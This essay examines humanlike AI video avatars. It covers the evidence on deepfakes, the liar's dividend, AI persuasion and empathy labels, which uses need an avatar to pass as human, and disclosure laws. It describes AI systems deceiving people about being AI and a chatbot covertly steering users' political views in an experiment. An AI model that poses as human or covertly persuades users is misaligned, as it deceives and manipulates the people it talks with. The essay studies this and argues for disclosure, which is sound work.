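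Harris argues in *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict* that the strength of video evidence depends mainly on its source. A clip from a reputable broadcaster is strong evidence, while the same clip from an anonymous account is weak evidence however realistic it looks. This was true before AI, because people could already mislead viewers by slowing a video down, hiring a lookalike or attaching a false caption. His earlier paper, *Video on demand*, argues that audiences find even poor footage compelling when they trust its source. Atencia-Linares (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, compares videos with the signals that animals send one another, and concludes that deepfakes may well produce more false positives yet still pose a negligible threat.

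*Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026), by two law professors and a philosopher, argues that courts could cope even in the worst case, where fakes cost nothing and match genuine recordings in every respect. Witnesses have always been able to lie, and early twentieth-century courts had to deal with paintings and photographs that were easy to falsify. Courts managed by letting each side attack the other's evidence and by asking where it came from. The three scholars think the public can learn the same habits and may end up with a better understanding of reality.

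The critics have the stronger argument about recordings. Few people who watch the evening news have ever checked the footage themselves, and perfect fakes give them no new reason to doubt a broadcaster that has been careful for years. Habgood-Coote is also right that the change Fallis describes is one of degree, which doesn't amount to losing touch with reality. But a change of degree can still reverse a decision, as the table of callers shows.

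Live calls from strangers are a much harder case for the critics, because a stranger has no broadcaster to vouch for them. Suppose a nurse who has never spoken to the press video-calls a reporter about deaths on her ward. A few years ago the reporter could see that she was a person and had only to judge whether she was telling the truth. If avatars are convincing and common, the reporter needs a staff card, a colleague's word or a meeting before the conversation can start, and a frightened nurse may refuse all of them. A proof of personhood would show that she is a person, but not that she works at the hospital. The hospital's press officer doesn't face these problems, because the reporter can confirm who they are by ringing the switchboard.

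If the critics are right that trust follows the source, convincing avatars shift trust towards people and organisations that already have a reputation, and away from newcomers, whistleblowers and eyewitnesses. Courtroom methods for testing witnesses do not help much here, because a court can order a witness to appear and spend a day on cross-examination, while someone who answers a stranger's call has perhaps a minute to judge the caller.

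### The liar's dividend

Once the public knows that software can forge a recording, anyone caught on a genuine one can call it a forgery. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the phrase "liar's dividend" for this benefit. Diamantis and colleagues recall two cases from 2024. Donald Trump falsely claimed that photographs of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally were fake, and people accused a British parliamentary candidate of being an AI, though the candidate was a real person. Rini describes a graver case from Gabon, where President Ali Bongo appeared in a video in late 2018 after a stroke. Opponents said the video was a deepfake. It was probably genuine, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup.

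In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether falsely dismissing a real scandal helps a politician keep support. In five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults each read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. The politician then either said nothing or falsely dismissed the story, by claiming that nobody can know what is true these days or by blaming opponents. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

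| Effect on support, in standard deviations, compared with saying nothing | Text reports, four experiments pooled | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to uncertainty | +0.17 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Blame opponents | +0.21 | No significant effect | +0.14 |

Both lies helped the politician when the scandal was reported in writing. In the first experiment, 44% of those who read about the scandal and heard no reply said they would not support the politician, and either lie reduced that share to between 32% and 34%. The lies worked even on supporters of the other party. They mostly failed against video, succeeding in one of four attempts.

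Schiff and colleagues also compared the appeal to uncertainty with a plain denial that did not mention fake news. The false claim of misinformation did better by 0.06 standard deviations, a difference small enough to be chance, so some of the liar's dividend may come from denial itself. The false claim also did better than an apology, by 0.10 standard deviations.

The reassuring result for video dates from 2021 and 2022 and may not last. Participants had reason to think video harder to fake than text, and 22% of those in the first experiment had never heard of deepfakes. By November 2022 that share was 8%, and the only lie that worked against video dates from that month. Schiff and colleagues suggest that growing familiarity with deepfakes might explain this, but so might the midterm elections just before or a different mix of participants. If the public comes to think video is no harder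 to fake than a written report, the figures for text are a reasonable guess at how much liars would gain.

Interactive avatars add relatively little to the liar's dividend. A politician caught on tape needs the public to believe only that someone could have forged the tape, and generators of recorded video already make that plausible. The excuse also depends on the possibility of faking a known person, so replicas of real people support it and invented people hardly do. Live avatars extend the excuse to live appearances, as in Rini's news programme. A law that banned interactive avatars but not recorded fakes would leave most of the liar's dividend in place.

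### Does doubt spread?

Trust would collapse only if doubt about one video spread to videos in general, and then to people. The evidence for this is thin. Schiff and colleagues expected politicians' false claims of "fake news" to lower trust in the media generally, but they did not lower it compared with silence. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower than after an apology, perhaps because an apology confirms that the reporters were right. Trust may also have had little room to fall, since only 23% to 33% of those who heard no reply said they trusted the media. Each participant also heard only one or two such lies, so the study can't show what years of them would do.

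In a 2026 experiment, doubt about one chatbot spread slightly to others. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people who received a strong warning of bias found the chatbot less persuasive, by 0.31 standard deviations, and trusted AI chatbots in general less, by 0.10. This does not show whether doubt about avatars would spread to human strangers.

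*Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the research, cites findings that people do no better than chance at telling deepfakes from real videos and overrate their ability to do so. This worsens the first harm, belief in fakes. It probably slows the third, because people who are confident they can spot a fake have less reason to leave.

There is hardly any evidence on whether people withdraw from online discussion. *Do Deepfake Videos Undermine our Epistemic Trust?* notes that warnings of an epistemic crisis have often been hypothetical, with few real cases of harm, and looks for a real case in the war in Ukraine. The closest precedent is typed chat, where language models have been able to pass for people since at least 2025. Seth himself describes humans as still on X, arguing among the bots, and puts their departure in the future.

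An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could show a random half of participants Griffin at work and its pass rates, then have real strangers video-call everyone over the following month. They would measure how many calls each group answered, how long the calls lasted and how much people were willing to say. If the informed group was less willing to talk to these callers, all of them human, that would be the harm Seth predicts.

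Warnings about avatars can also make people distrust honest strangers. Cameron Jones, who ran the typed Turing tests, told UC San Diego that people should be "much less confident" that a stranger online is human. The advice is sound, but people who follow it will trust real strangers less. Harris worries that predictions of an epistemic apocalypse could fulfil themselves by teaching people to distrust reliable footage. He is right up to a point, since someone who thinks that a fifth of callers are avatars, when the true share is one in a hundred, will turn away many real people unnecessarily.

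### Can counterfeit people control opinion?

Dennett's fear for democracy rests partly on the assumption that talking machines can persuade people, and that assumption has held up well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. It beat elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics, spent eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000.

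In the fourth experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned the same people five to ten months later, the shift due to AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift due to human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither had a lasting effect on donations when people were asked to donate a second time.

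People also had to sit through the conversation, and were paid to do so. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied persuasion without that requirement in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot quietly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation allowed. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

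Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no vote (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7). The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The covert effect was smaller partly because people seldom brought up topics that let the chatbot make its argument. It raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added features to steer people towards economic topics. Attitudes shifted by only about 0.07 standard deviations among those who did, since a passing remark is much weaker than a full discussion. Participants also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

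By a rough estimate from the two results, moving a vote by one point at 21 points a conversation would take a full conversation with about one voter in twenty. In an electorate of 100 million, that is five million conversations, or well over a million hours of talk at 14 minutes each. They would have to happen shortly before polling day, because the effect wears off. Software could hold that many conversations in time, which hired canvassers could hardly do. But voters would have to agree to talk, and few Americans have firm views on basic income, so moving an election by one point would probably take many more conversations. One point could decide a close election, which is a serious worry but far short of the control that Dennett feared.

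Neither experiment used a face, and Velez and colleagues told participants they were using a chatbot and hid only its aim. Mistaking the AI for a person apparently makes little difference to how persuasive it is in an argument. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI talks people out of conspiracy theories even when they think it is human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concludes that chatbots succeed despite being recognised as AI, which hints that a disguise might add a little. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive. If the disguise adds so little, forbidding it would remove little of AI's power to persuade.

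Having to pass as human may make an AI avatar less persuasive. The AI in Hackenburg's experiments wrote 294-word replies in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, people found it more human, but its lead over debaters who had trained against it fell from 4.1 points to nothing. An avatar on a video call faces the same limits, because a 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say at an ordinary pace. To pass for a person, it has to give up the volume of facts that makes AI so persuasive. It would still argue about as well as a champion debater, in as many calls at once as its operator could pay for.

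A disguise should help an avatar more with getting a hearing. Chatbot users mostly choose the subject themselves, whereas a friend can bring up politics while chatting about the weekend, and few people would find that odd. In the romance-scam experiment, volunteers who took an AI for a person trusted it more than they trusted their human partners. Nobody has tried a similar experiment in which the AI appears on video and argues for a political opinion. An avatar posing as a friend would also need people to answer its calls. Dennett's two outcomes therefore work against each other, because counterfeit people can't reach citizens who have stopped talking to strangers online.

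## Whether any legitimate use needs an avatar that passes as human

There is no honest excuse for using an avatar that poses as a friend to win votes. In his Nautilus essay, Seth goes further, saying he cannot think of "a single legitimate situation" in which it is defensible that people can't tell an avatar from a person. Current Affairs also sees no benefit in letting AI appear human. Companies that sell avatars respond by listing many good uses, from tutoring to company for the elderly. But a use can be good without fooling anyone, so these lists don't show that any legitimate use needs an avatar that passes as human.

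### A test for need

For each use, one can ask whether it would keep its value if the user knew throughout that the partner was an AI. Let *V*(knows) be what the user gets from the call in that case, and *V*(fooled) what the same user gets while taking the avatar for a human. The gain from passing as human is

*V*(fooled) − *V*(knows).

If a use works no better when the user believes the avatar is human, the operator can tell the user the truth and lose nothing, so the use doesn't need an indistinguishable avatar. If it does work better, it matters whether the gain comes from deceiving someone who has not agreed to it, like the widower who rang the bereavement line.

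Both values belong to the person on the call. A shop may profit when callers mistake its avatar for a member of staff, because some of them would otherwise hang up or ask for a person, but it does so by overriding what those callers want.

Companies don't normally have to prove that anybody needs their products, but Seth's claim matters because it helps determine whether a ban would harm honest users. If no honest use depends on passing as human, honest users lose nothing from a rule against deceiving people. A rule against building avatars that can pass could still harm honest users, if the skill that lets an avatar pass also makes it easier to talk to.

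### The makers' case for realism

In Tavus's announcement of Griffin, chief executive Hassaan Raza argues that people communicate through expression, tone and timing as much as through words, but have had to do without these when talking to machines. An assistant keeps smiling when a user tells it something painful, for example, or interrupts when someone pauses to think. Users learn to simplify their sentences and avoid silences, which Raza calls "managing the machine", whereas in great conversations "you aren't thinking about the conversation at all".

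SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes Raza on an earlier Tavus model that answers quickly in a friendly chat and waits when the user asks for time to think. Another company, Runway, sells avatars that customers can build from a single image, and it makes a similar case. In *Building Interactive AI Characters Responsibly*, McDowell (2026) writes that people respond instinctively to eye contact and tone of voice, so a face can make a tutoring session more engaging than text.

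None of this requires the user to believe the avatar is human. A user who knows that Griffin is an AI still sees a nod at the right moment, and a cartoon fox that waited while a child worked out a sum would resolve all of Raza's complaints. Users can know they are talking to an AI without thinking about it, just as experienced drivers use the clutch without thinking about it.

Researchers have studied the effect of an avatar's realism separately from whether people believe it is human. *Talking surveys* (Krajcovic, Demcak and Kuric, 2026) cites earlier work in which people shared more with a virtual figure that behaved more realistically, whether they thought it was a human or a program. The paper's own study randomly assigned 80 people in the UK to answer follow-up questions from either a photorealistic HeyGen avatar or a text chatbot using the same language model. Answers averaged 29 words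 with the avatar and 14 with the chatbot. Participants knew the avatar was an AI, though one still wrote, "I feel like I'm talking with a human."

Talking takes less effort than typing, so the voice alone may explain the longer answers. People were also no more satisfied with the avatar. Of the 40 who used it, 18 would have preferred text and 13 would have kept the avatar. Some disliked the delays before its replies or found it eerie.

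One version of Raza's argument does extend to avatars that cannot be told from real people. Designers who remove every flaw that distracts users also remove the flaws that show the avatar is artificial. Stopping just short of that point is unattractive because a nearly human figure with small faults can disturb people more than a plainly artificial one, an effect known as the uncanny valley. Makers therefore have an honest reason to build avatars that could pass as human, but not to let users think the avatar is a person.

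Microsoft researchers found in 2025 that people trusted avatars on work calls more when the avatars were more realistic. Such an avatar represents a colleague, who can deserve that trust. When software generates the speech, extra trust is a benefit only if the software is trustworthy. McDowell concedes that an avatar can perform sincerity and empathy perfectly every time, whether or not the interaction deserves trust.

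### When people open up to a machine

In some interviews, passing as human is a disadvantage. USC ICT's *Dr. Gale Lucas's Human-AI Interaction Research Featured in Fast Company* (2025) describes a study that Lucas, of the University of Southern California, published in 2014. Participants spoke to a virtual interviewer in a clinical setting. The researchers told some of them that a human was controlling it and others that it was fully automated.

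Participants who believed the avatar was automated were less afraid of revealing things about themselves and did less to manage the impression they made. Human coders and facial-expression software both found them more willing to show sadness. Some participants remarked that they "would have said a lot more" if they had thought nobody was watching.

An avatar that passes as human is a worse tool than one that plainly isn't human for a clinic that wants honest answers about drinking or self-harm. Even if the clinic tells patients that the avatar isn't human, too much realism might make them less candid, because a patient who half suspects that a nurse is on the other end will hold back.

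A face may make people less open even when they know that no human is there. Krajcovic and colleagues cite two studies in which faces, including animated ones, made people disclose less when asked sensitive questions. In their own survey, people gave the avatar slightly more personal details than they gave the chatbot, but the difference could be due to chance. Knowing that the interviewer is a machine probably helps people to be frank, but giving it a lifelike face might help or hurt.

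Talking about feelings seems to help people whether they believe the listener is a human or an AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* cites a study in which 25 minutes of emotional disclosure brought psychological and relational benefits in both cases.

### What an AI label does to comfort

Consoling people is a stronger candidate for a use that needs an avatar to pass as human. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional situation and received an AI-written reply labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. They found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, when the label said human. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care.

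The same thing happens with medical advice. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports an experiment in which 1,050 people rated advice as less empathic (by 0.27 standard deviations) and less reliable (by 0.28) when it was labelled as AI rather than human. They found it equally easy to understand under either label.

A more recent study seems to disagree. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, used 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up: the 50 most human-sounding written by people and the 50 most human-sounding written by GPT-4. They labelled who wrote each text correctly, incorrectly or not at all. In the first experiment, they excluded 288 people who could not recall their instructions, which left 641. The table gives average ratings of overall quality, out of five.

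| Who wrote the advice | Labelled human | No label | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| GPT-4 | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |

Readers preferred GPT-4's advice under every label. Changing its label from human to AI lowered the rating by 0.22 points. The overall effect of the labels missed the team's strict threshold for significance, so they concluded that evidence of a bias against AI was limited. But 0.22 points is about 0.23 standard deviations, close to the medical result, so the two studies' results differ less than their conclusions do.

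The penalty for an AI label is small. If one person rated a reply labelled as human and another rated the same reply labelled as AI, the first would give the higher rating about 57 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. In the table, an AI labelled as AI scores 3.91 and a human labelled as human scores 3.64. That comparison also matters when deciding how to staff a helpline. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* cites another study in which people felt equally heard by AI and human partners when the labels were accurate. Had the charity told the widower the truth, he might have felt about as well supported as he would have by a human volunteer.

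Deception can still provide some extra comfort that a disclosed AI cannot, but the people comforted have not agreed to be deceived, and many would refuse. Rubin and colleagues found that people who wanted emotional engagement consistently chose a human. According to Festor and colleagues, participants in that work were willing to wait significantly longer for a human reply, even though an AI's was available at once. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of the field, finds the same preference even among people who sometimes rate AI's words as more empathic. An operator who hides the AI gives these people something they would have turned down. Because the label matters most for replies that express shared feeling, the deception mostly adds the belief that somebody feels for them.

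The extra comfort would also shrink as the practice spread. Some of Rubin's participants suspected, without prompting, that AI had helped write a "human" reply, and they felt less supported by it. Once callers know that unannounced avatars answer helplines, they will suspect real volunteers too.

All this evidence comes from short exchanges, most of them in text. Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human* notes that the effect still needs to be studied over prolonged emotional support. A label might matter less after a month of conversation, or it might matter more if the user has come to want the partner to care about them.

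### Customer service, training and film

The largest commercial uses lose little when viewers know the avatar is artificial. Victor Riparbelli, head of the avatar company Synthesia, said in *How AI digital doppelgängers could change the way we communicate* (2024), an episode of The TED AI Show, that almost all of Synthesia's customers tell viewers that their avatars are not real people. He gave the example of a bank customer who would much rather watch a short video than read ten pages about a mortgage application. The video can explain the application just as clearly when the customer knows the presenter is an avatar.

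Live customer service is a slightly harder case, because some callers have good reasons to want a human. A human agent may have discretion or take pity. A caller who describes a family crisis to a supposed employee, hoping to get a fee waived, is wasting the effort if there is no person to sympathize. Hiding the AI only means the caller finds out later what the agent can do.

Schneier on Security's *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (2025) goes further than a notice and proposes that such voices sound like machines. Callers would lose some of the ease Raza describes but would still get their answers.

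Tavus' *Our commitment to ethical AI* denies that the company builds for customers who choose its avatars over hiring a person, but Tavus also describes its target customers as including support teams that need "high-touch customer support without adding headcount". Companies can save wages with avatars that are openly identified as AI, unless callers then refuse to talk to them, in which case the saving depends on deceiving callers.

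Trainees often benefit from knowing that an avatar is not a real person. Tavus lists language practice and mock job interviews among its uses, and McDowell mentions a student who needs to practise a conversation a hundred times without judgment. The student can relax knowing that nobody is judging. USC ICT suggests that health workers could rehearse sensitive conversations with virtual patients for the same reason.

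Film needs digital doubles that an audience can't tell from people, but cinema audiences agree to the illusion when they buy a ticket. A rule about live calls would not affect film.

### A real person behind the face

In 2023, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, connected a brain implant to an on-screen avatar for a woman who could not speak after a stroke. The avatar moved its face and spoke the words she was trying to say, in a synthetic voice modelled on a recording from her wedding. Ideally, people on a call with someone in her position would notice nothing unusual. Passing as human matters a great deal here, and it is innocent because callers correctly believe that a human is speaking.

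A compulsory "AI" label could harm her. In the medical experiment, readers marked down advice attributed to a human working with AI for empathy and reliability as much as they did advice attributed to AI alone. Listeners might discount her words in the same way. A sensible rule would therefore depend on who chooses the words, regardless of what software draws the face. Such a rule is harder to apply if the software finishes her sentences, as a phone keyboard does, because at some point it is choosing the words for her.

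Translating one's own video is an easier case. Riparbelli says people find it odd at first to hear themselves speak a language they don't know. Their viewers lose nothing by knowing that software translated the video, just as with a dubbed film. Telling them also protects the speaker, who would otherwise take the blame for the software's mistakes.

A witness who fears reprisals needs to appear on video without being recognized. The 2020 documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* put the faces of volunteers on people fleeing anti-gay persecution, and disclosed the digital disguise at the start. The realistic faces let viewers see expressions that a blur would have hidden, and the film did not need to conceal the disguise to achieve this.

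The case changes when the person leaves the replica to talk alone. Tavus suggests that busy professionals could "share an avatar that makes them more accessible". Clients can get answers from it at midnight even if they know it is an avatar. If they don't know, they also wrongly believe that the professional has spent half an hour with them. Riparbelli makes a similar distinction. He thinks a chief executive can reasonably use an avatar for a strategy video, but that his own girlfriend would be disappointed to get a love letter from one.

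### Survivors' testimony and avatars of the dead

The pupils in Seth's example of Holocaust testimony know that the survivor has died, but they need to trust that each answer is her own. An avatar that moves smoothly from recorded answers to generated ones takes away that trust, because pupils can't tell which answers are hers. Seth says it makes no sense to ask what Henry VIII would have thought of Netflix. A good exhibit would play the survivor's recorded answers and, if a pupil asked something she was never asked, say so. This use therefore works better if pupils can tell where the testimony stops.

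A daughter who talks to an avatar of her dead father wants it to resemble him, but she doesn't need to believe that he is alive. Seth cites estimates that the market for such products, which evidently doesn't depend on deceiving the bereaved, will reach about $80 billion within a few years.

The test considers only the person on the call, so it doesn't settle whether these uses are right. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for thinking about systems that imitate people, distinguishes the person a system imitates from the people who talk to it or watch it. It mentions videos in which software-generated likenesses of dead or missing children, one of them 17 months old, narrate their own abuse. No viewer thinks the child is alive. If the video wrongs anybody, it wrongs the child, who never spoke those words and could not have agreed to them.

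Dementia is the most difficult case in this group. Some care homes already calm residents by playing recordings of their relatives. This is called simulated presence therapy, and the evidence for it is weak. Suppose a family gives a widow with advanced dementia a live avatar of her husband. She believes he has called, and she stops crying. Telling her the truth would distress her, and she would forget it within the hour. Her comfort depends on a false belief, and she can't consent to being deceived.

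Many carers nevertheless think it kinder to go along with such beliefs than to correct them. Her family and doctors might decide, after careful thought, to do so with an avatar, and Seth's claim would rule that out. This is at least a possible exception. But Tavus wants seniors to get "personalized attention, even when their loved ones can't be present," and they are a far larger group. Most older people can understand that they are talking to an AI, and hiding it from them mainly saves the family from having to visit.

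### Companionship and dependence

Tavus also sells companions, called PALs, that "listen, remember, and are always present". Buyers know that PALs are AI, as do users of Replika, a companion chatbot. *The role of socio-emotional attributes in enhancing human-AI collaboration* cites research in which 74% of Replika users said its expressions of care and love improved their mood and gave them a sense of companionship. The research drew partly on user reviews, which people who had abandoned the app were presumably less likely to write, so the share of all users who benefit may be lower. Still, it shows that people can feel companionship with a chatbot they know is an AI.

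Suppose a lonely man chooses a lifelike companion and switches off its reminders that it is an AI because they spoil his evening. He is not deceived. Like someone absorbed in a novel, he knows the character isn't real but has chosen to forget that for a while, so that he can have a natural conversation without interruptions. Even he doesn't need an avatar that passes as human, since he would say it wasn't human if anyone asked him. It would become a problem if he could no longer answer correctly. The 76-year-old who died on his way to meet the chatbot "Big sis Billie" had lost track of the difference between a chatbot and a person, even though it had only sent him text.

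Knowing that an avatar is artificial doesn't protect people from becoming dependent on it. Olteanu and colleagues raise concerns that people may become emotionally dependent on humanlike systems in the long term, and that machines expressing feelings they can't have may devalue sincere expressions of emotion. *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports sweeping new Chinese rules against "emotional dependence" on chatbots. A ban on deception would not address this harm, because it arises whether or not the user is fooled.

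A human appearance may make the harm worse. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026), 193 students had a short scripted session with a counsellor they knew was an AI. The counsellor looked either machine-like or human, and it talked about its own experiences and emotions not at all, a little or in depth. Students felt most intimacy with the machine-like counsellor when it disclosed a little, and less when it went deeper. Ratings of the human-looking counsellor generally rose the more it disclosed.

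A human face can lead people to accept talk of deep feelings that they would find off-putting from an obvious machine, even though they know they are talking to an AI. One brief session can't show that this leads to dependence, but the finding is a reason to limit what AI companions claim about their own feelings, which would be a more direct remedy than limiting how they look.

### Deception by agreement, and deception of suspects

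A few uses, most clearly experiments, lose all their value if the person on the call knows the avatar is an AI. Tavus could measure how often Griffin-Lite passes as human only by letting people think they were talking to another participant. Researchers who mislabel an AI's words, as Rubin's team did, also need participants to believe something false. Volunteers agree to take part, though they usually can't agree to the specific deception. Festor and colleagues got their participants' consent, told them the truth afterwards and had approval from an ethics board. With those safeguards and a low-stakes conversation, most people would accept the deception.

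A fraud drill needs a replica that is good enough to be believed, but it may not need a perfect one. In such a drill, a company tells its staff that it will test them at some point with a fake call. Months later, a replica of the chief executive, made with the executive's permission, asks an accountant for an urgent transfer. The accountant agreed to be tested but can't know which call is the test. The drill is meant to teach staff to ring back on a known number however convincing the caller seems, and they can learn that from a moderately good replica.

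In 2024 the British phone company O2 introduced Daisy, an AI with the voice of a chatty grandmother that keeps telephone fraudsters talking so that they have less time for real victims. A fraudster would hang up if he knew Daisy was an AI, so the benefit depends entirely on deceiving someone who hasn't consented. Yet it is hard to see how this wrongs him, since a man trying to steal a pensioner's savings has no claim to know whether he is talking to a real pensioner. Daisy is only a voice, but the same reasoning would apply to a version with a face, which would be a counterexample to Seth's claim as he worded it.

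Undercover police work relies on the same justification, but with much more at stake. An officer could use a synthetic face to pose as a child and catch adults who approach children online. If the officer chooses the words, this is a human in disguise, which the law in many countries already allows. An AI that held a thousand such conversations by itself would be different, because it could talk people into offences they would not otherwise have attempted and would deceive every innocent person it contacted by mistake. Police would need permission for each operation and a record of what the avatar said.

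### Whether these uses justify general release

Only a few uses need an AI to pass as human: running experiments and fraud drills, deceiving criminals, and perhaps caring for some people with dementia. Each has an operator whom officials can identify and a limited set of people to call, so a licence would work for all of them. These uses don't justify giving undisclosed, indistinguishable avatars to everyone who uses Tavus's platform.

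The case for wide release has to rest on uses where people know they are talking to an AI and benefit from natural conversation. Those benefits are plausible, though the evidence for them is still modest, and a ban on building lifelike avatars would prevent them. They justify releasing an avatar that looks and talks like a person, but not letting an operator hide from users that it is an AI.

Avatar makers already accept most of the case for disclosure. McDowell says Runway encourages clear disclosure, requires it in some contexts, and bars its avatars from imitating professional therapy. Tavus lists disclosure among its commitments. If that means disclosure to the person on the call, Tavus could build in a notice that its customers can't remove, and it would lose only the customers who intended to deceive.

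## Disclosure, marking and proof of being human as alternatives to a ban

If Tavus built in a notice that its customers could not remove, much of the case for a ban would weaken, because people would know they were talking to an AI and could still talk to it naturally.

A duty to disclose is also easier to write into law than a ban. To ban indistinguishable avatars, someone must decide how often an avatar has to pass as a real person, with which judges and for how long. A disclosure duty applies to every avatar, however convincing. Dennett's demand for an indelible mark is also most naturally read as a call to mark avatars rather than ban them.

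### The European duty to disclose

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph covers providers, meaning those who develop an AI system and put it on the market or into use under their own name. They must design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists avatars among the systems covered. The duty also applies to providers outside the EU if the system's output is used there, so Tavus's location in San Francisco does not exempt it.

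The Commission applies the duty only to an AI system built for a real two-way exchange, in which the AI communicates directly with a human being and not through a human intermediary. The woman who speaks through an avatar after a stroke chooses the words herself, so the first paragraph of Article 50 does not seem to require anyone to announce her as an AI.

Police may use undisclosed systems that the law authorises for investigating crime, though not on a public line for reporting offences. Providers also need not disclose that a system is AI when this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the Commission judges this by an average member of the system's actual audience, which usually means more disclosure where children or older people are likely to be on the call. The exception covers fewer avatars as the technology improves.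 It might cover a cartoon fox that teaches fractions, but it could not cover Griffin.

Stephenson Harwood, another law firm, explains that notice must be clear and accessible and must come by the first interaction. According to Ropes & Gray, neither a line in the terms and conditions nor a vague label such as "agent" is enough.

Providers must also put a machine-readable mark in synthetic audio and video. Deployers, the businesses and public bodies that use the system, must label deepfakes with a notice people can see or hear without special tools. The Commission counts a lifelike figure who could plausibly exist as a deepfake, so the term can cover invented people as well as replicas of real ones.

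An amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed much of the Act, but it did not give companies more time to disclose, as some thought. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the delay covers the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The only extension under Article 50 gave generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. That date has passed, and Griffin would not have qualified anyway because Tavus announced it in October.

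Breaking Article 50 can cost a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities handle most of the enforcement. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are meant to keep enforcement consistent, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to mark files and label deepfakes. It does not cover the notice that an avatar must give on a call, so each provider can choose its own wording and placement.

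For live avatars, the disclosure rule is weakest on timing. Under the guidelines, people should be "effectively and consistently informed throughout the lifecycle of the AI system", but "lifecycle" refers to the years a product is in use. A company can apparently satisfy the rule with one clear sentence at the start of an hour-long call. The Act also leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A man who calls an old friend using a replica of someone else therefore does not have to label it under Article 50, though the company that supplied the replica still had to build in the first notice.

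### State laws in America, and China's rules

The United States has no general federal equivalent, but state laws cover particular uses, such as selling with bots, running companion chatbots or putting synthetic performers in advertisements. China has the broadest labelling rules, which apply to the people who post synthetic content as well as the companies that generate it.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires |
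|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Providers of AI that talks to people | Notice by the first interaction, unless obvious |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Professional users of deepfakes | A label people can see or hear, at first exposure |
| California's bot law, 2019 | Anyone who uses a bot deceptively to sell something or sway a vote | Clear disclosure, which is a complete defence |
| Utah's AI law, 2024, amended 2025 | Businesses dealing with consumers | An honest answer when a customer clearly asks; licensed professions must volunteer it in high-risk conversations |
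| New York's companion law, 2025 | Operators of AI companions | Notice at the start and at least every three hours |
| California's companion law, 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | Notice if a reasonable person would be misled; three-hourly reminders for known minors |
| New York's synthetic performer law, 2026 | Producers of advertisements | Conspicuous disclosure of a performer who is not a real person |
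| China's labelling measures, 2025 | Generation services, platforms and users who post | A visible or audible label, plus a hidden one in the file's data |

None of the American laws in the table would clearly have protected the widower. California's bot law does not apply, because the charity neither sold him anything nor asked for his vote. Utah's rule would help only if he asked whether he was talking to an AI, and he had no reason to. The two companion laws probably do not cover a bereavement line that he rings once, and both exempt customer service, one of the main uses of Tavus's platform.

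Legislators meant the three-hour reminder for teenagers who spend whole evenings with a chatbot, and someone who talks to an avatar on a thirty-minute video call would never see it. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, took a more flexible approach in its December 2025 draft rules on humanlike AI. The draft called for a reminder when a user first opened the service or logged in again, when the user showed signs of excessive dependence, and after two hours of continuous use.

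Utah gives businesses the best incentive to disclose their use of AI. It shields them from penalties under its disclosure rules if the AI identifies itself at the start and throughout the conversation. Few other legislatures have rewarded continuous disclosure over a single notice.

### What Tavus has done with Griffin

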